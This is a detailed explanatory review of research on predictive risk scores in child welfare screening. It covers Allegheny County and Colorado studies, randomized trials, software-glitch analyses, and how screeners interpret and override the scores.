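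Removals within six months fell significantly after neglect referrals, and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount after abuse referrals. This pattern only weakly supports the county's interpretation that the tool helped, because a significant change in one group and an insignificant change in the other don't establish that the two changes differ. The racial gap in removals disappeared and the gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent, but the county doesn't mark either result as statistically significant. The pandemic also covered about 12 of the 17 months.

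### The study of race by Rittenhouse and colleagues

The most thorough before-and-after study, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. That end date left six months to follow the last families before the pandemic. The researchers counted a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child, and as white if it included a white child and no Black children. They left out referrals about families with an open case.

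Two of the paper's authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool. They disclose in the paper that they also have interests in a company that sells data analysis. The lead author, Katherine Rittenhouse, is an economist who did not help develop the tool. Other researchers can ask the county for the data.

The main calculation is a regression of this form:

$$y_{it} = \beta_0\,\text{Black}_{i} + \beta_1\,\text{Post}_{t} + \beta_2\,(\text{Black}_{i} \times \text{Post}_{t}) + \beta_3 X_{it} + \gamma_m + \gamma_y + \varepsilon_{it}$$

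Here *y* is 1 if the county screened in referral *i* in month *t* and 0 if it did not. "Black" is 1 for a Black referral, and "Post" is 1 after the launch. *X* stands for details such as the allegation, the type of reporter and the children's ages. The two γ terms absorb differences between months and years, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β₀ is the racial gap before the tool, and β₂ is the change in that gap afterwards. These are the main results, in percentage points:

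| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Change in gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all neglect referrals | 10.9 | −3.3 | 31% |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 | 48% |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Removed within three months, neglect referrals only | 3.7 | −1.9 | 51% |
| Removed within three months, with abuse referrals as the comparison group | 3.5 | −1.7 | 48% |

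In the simplest version of the regression, the screen-in rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. The overall gap therefore narrowed mainly because the county investigated a smaller share of Black families.

The racial gap narrowed most among referrals scored 18 to 20, where the default is to investigate. One explanation is that screeners had been closing more high-risk white referrals than high-risk Black ones, and the default made them treat the two groups more alike. The researchers scored referrals from every year with the newest version of the model, so this group only roughly matches the families flagged to screeners at the time.

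### How well the assumption holds

In the yearly figures, the racial gap in screening dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the narrowing lasted among high-scoring referrals. The later widening resembles the fading that the first Stanford evaluation found. The quarterly figures are harder to interpret because the gap was unusually small in the quarter just before the launch, so the later quarters don't look like an improvement. The researchers found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch, which is the main support for their assumption.

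They also write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in how the county screened or investigated. But the Stanford evaluation describes two such changes at the launch, to field visits and to the screeners' role. Both concerned referrals that the county had a choice about, so using abuse referrals as a comparison group can't remove their influence. The estimates are best read as the combined effect of the tool and these changes.

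### From fewer investigations to fewer removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues checked whether some other effort to reduce disparities explained the drop in the removal gap by adding abuse referrals to their analysis, starting from 2015 because older records no longer exist. The gap hardly changed for those referrals, which supports the idea that the tool contributed to the drop.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. It is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

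The narrowing of the racial gap in removals also looks large beside the screening result. For every 100 referrals, the gap in investigations narrowed by about 3.3 and the gap in removals by about 1.7. If the tool affected removals only by adding or preventing investigations, about half of those investigations would have to be ones that end in removal. Among all the neglect referrals that the county screened in, 9.2 percent led to a removal within three months. Part of the difference could arise because the tool may have changed which families of each race the county investigated by more than the totals suggest, and high-scoring families have children removed more often. Even so, the true effect on removals may be smaller than 1.7 points.

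### Comparing children with the same potential for harm

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since Black and white children who are referred might face different levels of danger. The researchers therefore also estimated the unwarranted disparity, which is the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They counted a child as having that potential if the child would enter foster care within six months of being left at home.

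Nobody observes this outcome for families the county investigated. Suppose the county receives 1,000 referrals about Black children, investigates 500, and later removes 15 of the other children from their homes. If 45 of the investigated children would also have been in danger without a visit, 60 were at risk in total, and screeners investigated 75 percent of them and 48 percent of the others. If the number were 135 instead of 45, those rates would be 90 percent and 43 percent.

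In symbols, if μ is the share of a group at risk, then:

$$P(\text{screened in} \mid \text{at risk}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{screened out and at risk})}{\mu}$$

A similar formula covers the children who are not at risk. The researcher applies both formulas to each race, subtracts to find the racial gap in each category, and averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of children in each category. The only unknown is μ for each race.

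If calls were assigned randomly, every screener would receive a similar mix of families. Researchers could then use the outcomes for screeners who screened out nearly everyone to estimate how often referrals in the whole mix end badly without an investigation. Allegheny County doesn't appear to assign calls randomly, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the racial gap in screening. Before the tool, Black referrals were between 8.8 and about 10.5 percentage points more likely to be screened in than white referrals with the same potential for harm. Afterwards, the gap was between 6.2 and 7.2 points.

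The method comes from Jason Baron and colleagues, who studied Michigan. They found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that disparity. If Allegheny is similar, most of the unfairness arises after call screening, when staff don't use the score. Baron and colleagues later found similar disparities in national data.

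Both calculations use a stand-in for harm. Baron and colleagues used a new investigation within six months. Rittenhouse and colleagues used foster care placement because the tool doesn't directly influence it, and they reported similar results with investigations. But if the county removes Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, some of the unfair gap will look justified with this measure.

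### Did decisions improve?

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool reduced disparities while making decisions better for children of both races. They base this on the following shares of neglect referrals:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
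| Screened in, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but at least the false positive rates are shares of all referrals, so they aren't comparable with the rates in most audits. All the changes are statistically significant. Missed removals fell only among high-scoring referrals. Investigations that didn't lead to removal became more common among those referrals and less common among lower-scoring ones.

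The fall in missed removals is the weakest evidence. The county investigates all abuse referrals, so they offer no comparison. The figures for abuse referrals imply that removals within six months fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter, although the three-month figures show no such decline. If removals became rarer for reasons unrelated to screening, fewer screened-out children would enter care even if screeners made the same decisions as before.

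The drop in unsubstantiated investigations is larger. A general trend doesn't explain it, because the corresponding share rose for abuse referrals. But the developers had thought confirmed neglect findings were too poorly defined for the model to predict.

Whether families are better off also depends on how the harm of missing a child compares with the harm of a needless investigation. The researchers say they don't know the harms and benefits of an investigation. They think any harm to high-scoring families from extra visits is unlikely to outweigh the gains. This is a reasonable judgment about priorities, but the data don't show whether it is correct.

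The tool may also have reduced differences between screeners. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals in each period, the racial gap varied much less from screener to screener after the launch. Some of the earlier variation was probably chance, since a gap calculated from 20 referrals is very imprecise.

The paper warns other agencies not to assume they would get the same results. Much of the reduction seems to come from the high-risk default, and a tool that only displays a number might not have the same effect.

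### When the score was wrong

A software error gave researchers more evidence of how staff use the score. For some time after the launch, database queries sometimes returned zeros for families that had records, so screeners saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for referrals up to December 2017 and found that most were close.

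Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among referrals that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators later opened cases for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

The pattern was similar but weaker for the mandatory label. Staff screened in 66 percent of the referrals that carried it, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Overall, the county investigated about as many families as before, but its choices followed the correct scores more closely.

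The result is encouraging, but it applies to a particular kind of mistake, in which the software had lost records that screeners could still see in the county's database. A screener who read the file could notice a dangerous history without knowing that the score was wrong. The study doesn't show that staff would notice if the model gave too much weight to a father's old jail record, because the record in front of them would be correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to work without a score. People hired later might rely on it more.

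In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova looked more closely at which families the glitch affected. The errors were partly predictable from other facts about a case, so families with underestimated scores may have been in more danger than families with the same correct score but no error. Some of the difference in investigations could therefore have arisen without staff correcting for the errors.

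The later paper still found strong evidence that screeners did not overlook families whose scores were too low. But when a score that was too high triggered the mandatory label by mistake, staff seemed more likely to investigate, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such referrals, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Two answers on race and class

Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect of the tool on racial disparities. The county screened in 68 percent of referrals involving Black children before the launch and 62 percent afterwards. For other children, the figures were 59 and 53 percent, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. If the county had investigated the same number of families strictly by score, the gap would have been 15 points, which is consistent with the score-alone comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

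The study used the neighborhood poverty rate to measure class. In neighborhoods where at least 20 percent of families were poor, the screen-in rate fell from 66 to 58 percent. Elsewhere, it fell from 61 to 57 percent. The gap shrank from 5 points to 1, but the regression showed no statistically significant effect of the tool. If screening decisions had followed the score alone, the gap would have been 11 points. A neighborhood's poverty rate is a rough measure of a family's income, so this is limited evidence about poor families themselves.

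The finding on race seems to conflict with that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, but the smaller study, which used 23,626 referrals and ended in 2017, couldn't have ruled out a change of 3 points. Its estimate for high-risk referrals also suggests a smaller racial gap, but is too imprecise to count as a finding. The two papers on the glitch disagree about basic rates. The first reports that the county screened in about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the launch, and the second reports 63 and 57 percent. The larger study's estimate on race deserves more weight, but the smaller study is a reason not to treat it as settled.

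### The county's reading of the evidence

In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS published a review of this research. One of its headings claims that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The review is fair about some weaknesses, calling the evidence on case openings inconclusive and explaining why a simple before-and-after comparison can't prove causation.

Its main figures, however, come from a 2023 draft of the paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The draft reported that the tool cut the racial gap in screening by 83 percent among the highest-risk referrals and the gap in removals by 73 percent. The published paper puts these reductions at 65 and 48 percent. The removal figures aren't directly comparable, because the draft counted only families the county had screened in. Allegheny County still gives the draft's figures on a web page that summarizes the review.

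The review also repeats the second Stanford evaluation's reductions of 32 percent in the investigation gap and 100 percent in the removal gap, without noting that the county's earlier summary didn't mark them as significant. It cites the first paper on the glitch as evidence that screeners use the score carefully, but omits that paper's finding that the tool did not significantly change disparities.

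The county lists three studies that support its conclusion. Two use Allegheny records from overlapping years, so any other change in the county would affect both. The summary of the second evaluation calls the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues independent, although two of that study's authors built the tool. The third is a randomized trial in Colorado, which doesn't need the parallel-trends assumption.

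## Randomized trials in Colorado

Two Colorado counties have run randomized trials of risk scores at the screening stage. Staff saw scores for a randomly chosen group of the families they discussed, so other changes in the county affected families with and without scores alike. Only the larger trial, by Grimon and Mills, produced much evidence about what happened to the children.

### Team decisions with no default

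The larger trial took place in one of Colorado's biggest counties, where 92 percent of residents are white and the median household income is about 15 percent above the national median. The county investigated about 30 percent of the referrals in the study, well below the national rate.

Teams of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, make the decisions. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning. In each, one member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document, and the team talks until everyone agrees.

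Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland built the county's tool, which is closely related to the Allegheny one. They trained it on about 500,000 records of children referred across Colorado and used fewer kinds of data than in Allegheny. The model relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection, along with demographic details and limited data from other social services. It does not use the current allegation, because the text of new calls never reaches the state's servers. Its AUC is 0.76. The developers and the county have agreed not to disclose which variables the LASSO kept.

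After hearing the allegation, someone on the team, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, displayed the highest most prominently, and included a chart of removal rates by score. It didn't explain the scores or recommend a decision. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it, and the notes record a score in 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Investigators had no access to the tool.

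### How the trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. When a household first appeared, software randomly assigned it to the tool group or the control group. The team could see scores on screen only for the tool group. Households were meant to keep their assignment if someone reported them again.

Grimon and Mills compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not the team had looked at the score. They therefore measured the effect of making a score available, using this regression:

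$$Y_i = \delta_0 + \delta_1\,\text{Access}_i + \gamma_{s(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *Y* is the outcome for child *i*, "Access" is 1 for the tool group and 0 for the control group, and δ₁ is the effect of the tool. The γ term adjusts for the number of siblings in some families, which a coding error made necessary, and ε is again the unexplained part.

### An index built from hospital visits

The agency's records depend partly on its workers' decisions, so the researchers used statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that other research has linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

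To combine the counts into a "harm index", they first put them on a common scale. They subtracted the control group's average from each count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely children vary. They then averaged the six results:

$$H_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here *x* is child *i*'s number of visits of type *k*, and *x̄* and *s* are the control group's average and standard deviation for that type. Finally, they rescaled the index so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower value means less harm.

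The index gives each type of visit equal weight, however rare the type, so one visit with a maltreatment diagnosis changes the index far more than one ordinary emergency visit. A single visit can also count as several types, so an emergency admission after an assault can count as high-priority, as an injury and as an intentional injury.

| Outcome | Average per child, control group | Change with the tool | p-value |
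|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority visits | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The harm index meets that standard, but none of its six parts does. Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

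The most striking result was that the tool cut the share of children in the top 1 percent of the harm index by 60 percent, or about 20 children. About 1.5 percent of the control group were in that range. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which suggests that the drop did not come from families in the tool group avoiding doctors.

The tool did not change the share of children the county investigated. It also had no significant effect on repeat referrals or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

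### Why outcomes improved without following the score

Before the trial, the researchers noted in their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economists' experiments, that the county was investigating many of the lowest-risk cases and screening out many of the highest-risk ones. The tool did not get teams to investigate more high-scoring children, which would have been an obvious way for it to help. Teams without the tool investigated children at about the same rate whatever their score, and seeing the scores changed this very little.

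Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the tool chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence comes from the children whom teams screened out. Random assignment should have given the groups with and without the tool the same level of danger at the start. If screened-out children in the tool group later came to less harm, teams with the tool must have been screening out safer children. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower than for screened-out children in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

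Other results support the same conclusion. Investigators recorded injuries for 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Among children who scored 16 to 20, teams with the tool were more likely to pick those with worrying hospital visits in the previous six months, although no team could see medical records.

A high score does not always justify an investigation. The law requires an allegation that would count as abuse or neglect for an investigation, and the county had already investigated 30 percent of the top-scoring children within the previous year. Teams may have been considering whether another visit would help rather than how high the risk was.

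The size of the effect is harder to explain. If the whole gain came from choosing different families to investigate, the average fall of 0.05 in the harm index across all children equals a fall of about 0.17 for each child investigated. That is more than a third of the gap in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Redirecting the same number of visits seems unlikely to produce such a large gain, so the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

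### What the discussion notes show

To find out what changed in the meetings, the researchers grouped the language in the teams' notes into 131 topics. They then tested whether the topics could predict which discussions had included a score. The AUC was about 0.55, so the notes from discussions with and without a score differed only slightly.

Grimon and Mills also searched the notes for particular words. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", from 65 to 69 percent. They suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together the family's history, so teams could focus more on the current allegation and what had changed since earlier ones.

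This is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. The list of time words includes "past" and "history" as well as "new" and "current", so the total would also rise if teams talked more about old cases. In their 2022 registration, the researchers planned to look for words about the severity of the allegation, such as signs of an injury.

The tool helped most in harder cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This is consistent with the score freeing up attention, although there was also more harm to prevent in these cases. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, prompted teams to think about the family's history.

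### Simulating decisions by the algorithm alone

The law did not allow a third group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They ranked the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. For children about whom the score and the team agreed, they used the recorded outcomes. For the others, they had to make assumptions:

| | Score would investigate | Score would screen out |
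|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Recorded outcome | Recorded outcome, assuming the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| **Team screened out** | Recorded outcome minus an assumed benefit from a visit | Recorded outcome |

They tried a range of values for the assumed benefit, *R*, but did not let any child's index fall below the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits:

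$$H_i^{\text{simulated}} = \max(H_i - R,\ H_{\min})$$

If *R* is 0.5, a child with an index of 0.8 improves to 0.3. A child with no relevant visits can't improve, and most of the children probably had none, since only 43 percent went to a hospital for any reason after the referral.

The simulation assumes that children lose nothing when the county cancels a visit, which favors the algorithm. It also assumes that every new visit has the same benefit, up to the limit, and that none does harm. Teams with the tool did better than the simulated algorithm unless the assumed benefit was very large, but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is stronger than this result supports.

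Another simulation examined whether the county should require teams to investigate children with very high scores, as Allegheny's high-risk protocol does by default. It focused on children who scored 20 but whom teams had screened out. Their harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average in the control group, but only 0.1 above in the tool group. A mandatory rule might therefore help teams that have no score, but add little for teams that do.

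This argument depends on the assumption that children with more hospital visits are the ones an investigation would have helped. The difference between the two groups of top-scoring children is also not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

The researchers needed fewer assumptions to compare which families the county would investigate. If the county had relied on the algorithm alone, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the algorithm.

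### Investigations of Black children

In the control group, Black children were 19 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with the same score. The gap was widest among children with below-average scores. Grimon and Mills report this gap as 60 points in their text but 43 points in their main regression. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children.

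This could mean a low score made teams question an unfounded suspicion. But only 170 children in the trial, or about 4 percent, were Black. When the researchers divided them by group and by high or low score, the smallest subgroup had 23 children, so one child could change its investigation rate by more than 4 percentage points.

The result also depends on the method. It was no longer significant when the researchers added hospital records of race, or when they used the full range of scores instead of dividing children into high and low. The full-range test was the one they had registered in advance. Across all scores, the racial gap in investigations fell by 13 points, which was not significant either.

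The harm index improved more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for others. None of these differences is statistically significant.

### How strong is the main result?

The researchers registered their plans, which limited their freedom to choose outcomes that suited the results. According to the AEA RCT Registry, they listed hospital injuries among their primary outcomes in 2020 and specified the hospital measures in more detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. But they did not say how they would combine the measures, so they chose the harm index later.

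The researchers tried four other ways of combining hospital visits into an index. All showed a reduction in harm, but the p-values ranged from 0.045 to 0.100, so whether the result is statistically significant depends on the index. Even with the original index, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations to almost no effect.

Another reason for caution is that the trials registered many outcomes, so a few p-values just below 0.05 could easily arise by chance. The registered outcomes also included repeat referrals and removals, neither of which changed significantly.

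A coding error also disrupted the randomization. In the first months, the software overwrote some families' assignments, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 created two new problems. When a referral included children from both groups, the software moved them all to the tool group, which affected 80 control children. It also began assigning siblings separately if no mother was listed, so three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of all being in the control group, instead of one in two.

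The researchers corrected for the sibling problem by comparing the affected children with others from families of the same size, for whom the assignment was still random. This correction is sound, and the two groups look similar on the characteristics recorded before the trial. The researchers also tested the extreme assumption that none of the 80 children who switched groups had any relevant hospital visits. Under that assumption, the estimated effect shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101).

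The estimates also changed between drafts. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent fall in injuries and a fall of 0.06 standard deviations in the harm index. The February 2026 version gives 21 percent and 0.05, for the same number of children. Grimon and Mills disclose that a highly significant reduction in health disparities, reported in earlier versions, came from a mistake in the use of statistical software. They also withdrew an earlier finding that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children, because it came from including 544 children whose teams had not used the tool.

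Neither author built the tool, and Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded their work. But the trial was part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who both worked on the Allegheny tool. Vaithianathan's center also supplied the scores and the record of which group each family was in. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry originally listed an investigator from her university, but later versions do not.

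Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of 20 children. That saving depends on the unplanned result for the most severely harmed 1 percent, so it is one of the less reliable figures in the paper.

### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County, Colorado, had tried a similar tool earlier. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the tool uses child welfare records and data on eligibility for public benefits, and the county introduced it in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial. Vaithianathan led the development, with advice from Putnam-Hornstein. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) credits two foundations and the state's Department of Human Services with supporting the project.

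Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial. The county randomized teams by day rather than families, so a team had the scores on some days and not on others. The evaluators found that the tool slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates, according to Grimon and Mills. In the larger trial, neither changed significantly.

Randomizing by day is reasonable for studying how teams work but poorly suited to studying what happens to children later. If teams have scores on half of all days, a family reported three times has only a one-in-eight chance of never being scored. Most referrals involve families who have been reported before, so many control families eventually receive a score, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The pandemic disrupted the trial further. The trial therefore couldn't detect effects on children,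 so its lack of results on their welfare doesn't contradict the larger trial.

### Newer evidence from other counties

No one appears to have repeated the larger Colorado trial with the same hospital measures. The closest newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score along with the usual records.

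In Northampton, access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the highest-risk children and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Northampton staff seem to have acted on high scores much more directly than the Colorado teams did.

The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but it is less direct evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. Some of the fall could be because children in foster care are no longer at home, where their parents might be reported again. The extra placements are also hard to judge without knowing whether those children were better off in care.

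A larger study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), used about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States where, because of technical limits, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. When teams could see the score, they screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the families they did screen in to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They did not change their decisions on higher-risk referrals, and the effects weakened over time. The study was not randomized, so it relies on the parallel-trends assumption.

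## Watching and interviewing the workers who use the scores

The Colorado trials measured what staff did when they could see a score, but gave little evidence of what staff thought of it. A team that screens out a family with a score of 19 may distrust the model, know something that isn't in the records, or have decided before anyone looked at the score. The dataset would show the same decision in each case, but researchers who sit with screeners or record their meetings can sometimes find out the reason.

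What researchers see workers do can also contradict what workers say about themselves. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe an Allegheny screener who said the score had never changed a recommendation. But they watched the same screener switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule.

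One such story can't show how often this happens. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, but saw them use the score in only 21 decisions. Even if they had seen no undue deference in 21 independent decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.87²¹, or about 5 percent. The true rate could be even higher because a few people made all the decisions, so the decisions may not have been independent.

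The 13 workers also seem to be the same ones Cheng and colleagues interviewed about race, and many of the same researchers wrote both papers. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

### What teams say when they see the score

Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film its screening meetings soon after it introduced its risk scoring tool in 2019. They filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the verbatim transcripts, which cover 207 referrals. Teams could see scores for a random subset of these referrals, but the paper doesn't report how many.

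The teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. They went through the family's history and the new report, discussed what to do, and only then looked up the score. If it matched their view, they said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its view. This is a weakness, because when a team and the model make the same mistake, the score will reassure the team instead of prompting it to check.

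Middling scores frustrated the teams. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless. After a long discussion of a difficult case, one team took a score of 8 as a sign that the model's prediction was as uncertain as their own judgment. But an 8 indicated fairly low risk, since children with scores below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance of removal within two years. The screen showed the removal rate for each score, but the teams discussed only the scores.

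Kawakami and colleagues found the same habit in Allegheny County, where screeners generally disregarded scores of about 10 to 14. Supervisors complained about "yellow reports", named for the color in the middle of the display.

### How workers explain away a disagreement

The Douglas teams paid most attention to scores that surprised them, but they usually looked for a flaw in the model rather than in their own decision. They said the model gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context they had.

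Some of these explanations were sound. The Douglas model used no information about the current allegation, so it couldn't account for a child's fresh injury. In another case, a team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. The team was more concerned about a new step-parent.

Other explanations were wrong. The model didn't use parents' criminal records, but workers assumed that a record would raise the score. One suggested that a score was probably low because the only record was a drunk-driving charge. The teams had just read those records themselves and seem to have assumed that the model used them too.

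Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 led a worker to ask again whether the child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a team that saw a score of 20 decided to alert the colleagues already handling a report alleging that a child had been sexually abused. If teams saw scores for about half of the 207 referrals, the scores changed roughly 2 percent of those decisions.

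A logistic regression also found no association between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an influence. With a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from less than half as high to nearly twice as high. Even a strong association wouldn't have proved influence, because workers may respond to the same family history that the model uses.

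The workers knew that researchers were filming them and may have defended their decisions more carefully than usual. The recordings also come from the tool's first months. Still, the recordings capture what the workers said at the time, which is better evidence than their recollections.

### What Allegheny's screeners knew

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned, covers the months around the tool's launch in August 2016. The consultants interviewed 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners before the launch, then surveyed screeners twice.

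In the second survey, in early 2017, 17 of 18 screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and all 18 felt prepared to use it. But only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. Thirteen said it occasionally seemed wrong, and two said it often did.

In the first survey, 5 of 16 screeners said that the score rarely or never informed their recommendation. Three later explained that they had already decided by the time they ran it. With only 16 respondents, one person changes a result by about 6 percentage points.

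About five years after the launch, Kawakami and colleagues found that most workers knew very little about how the model worked. The workers remembered training on how to run the score, but few could recall anyone telling them which variables the model used. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it, and another compared using it to "religious faith".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A worker can understand that a score predicts removal without knowing how the software calculates it. The county had also replaced the model since the survey, and people are poor judges of how well they understand something.

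The county had withheld details of how the score worked from staff because it feared they might alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. Yet it had published a list of the variables. Screeners developed their own theories by betting on the score before running it. They also ran it with and without a family member to see how much that person's records affected the result.

Kawakami and colleagues compared these theories with the county's published description of the model:

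| What workers believed | Published description |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely correct |
| Public benefit records raise the score | The county dropped these records in November 2018 |
| The current allegation makes no difference | The model had used the type of allegation since 2018 |
| More people on the report means a higher score | True of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered the prediction |

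Workers may have been more accurate about large families than the table suggests, because the county's highest-score rule raises large households' scores. The comparison may also be out of date, since Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the county had moved to a newer version of the tool by 2021.

During the fieldwork, a screener who thought allegations did not affect the score added allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse to a case, reran it, and saw the score go up. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs, although nothing seemed to have changed. The supervisor had no way to find out whether someone had updated a record or the software had made a mistake.

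### Can a worker tell when a score is wrong?

Suppose a screener takes a mild complaint about an untidy home and sees a score of 19. The score might be high because of the records of a father who is in jail and has no contact with the child. Or it might be high because the software found three serious referrals under the mother's former name, which the screener's own search missed. The display is the same in both cases, although the screener should discount the score in the first and take it seriously in the second.

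Workers can catch some errors because they know things about the family that the model doesn't. Kawakami and colleagues describe a case in which staff knew that the father was in jail and overrode the score. They also saw workers discount repeated reports that parents in a dispute had made about each other. During Allegheny's software glitch, staff could still see the records that the model was missing, and they seem to have noticed scores that were too low.

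A badly chosen weight is much harder to spot from a single number. Someone who has seen thousands of scores might notice a pattern, but would rarely learn what happened to the families the county screened out. A worker may also reject a score for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model works, as the Douglas transcripts show, and nothing on the screen will correct the mistake.

Screeners don't always look at the file again when a score surprises them. When Hornby Zeller Associates asked screeners what they did if a score seemed wrong, nine said they told a supervisor and three said they went back to the records. More than 60 percent rarely or never searched the data warehouse again after a high score, mostly because they had already searched it. Searching before the score appears is a good independent check, but it doesn't explain the score.

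Several Allegheny workers wanted to see more about what affected the scores. One suggested showing the three factors with the most influence on each score, and another wanted to remove an item and watch the score change. Either would have helped in the invented case above. A list of factors could mislead, because the LASSO may keep one of several closely related variables almost by chance, but it would still be better than guessing. One worker who thought that the type of allegation affected the score already avoided entering too many allegations, so the fear of manipulation is a weaker objection to showing workers more than it seems.

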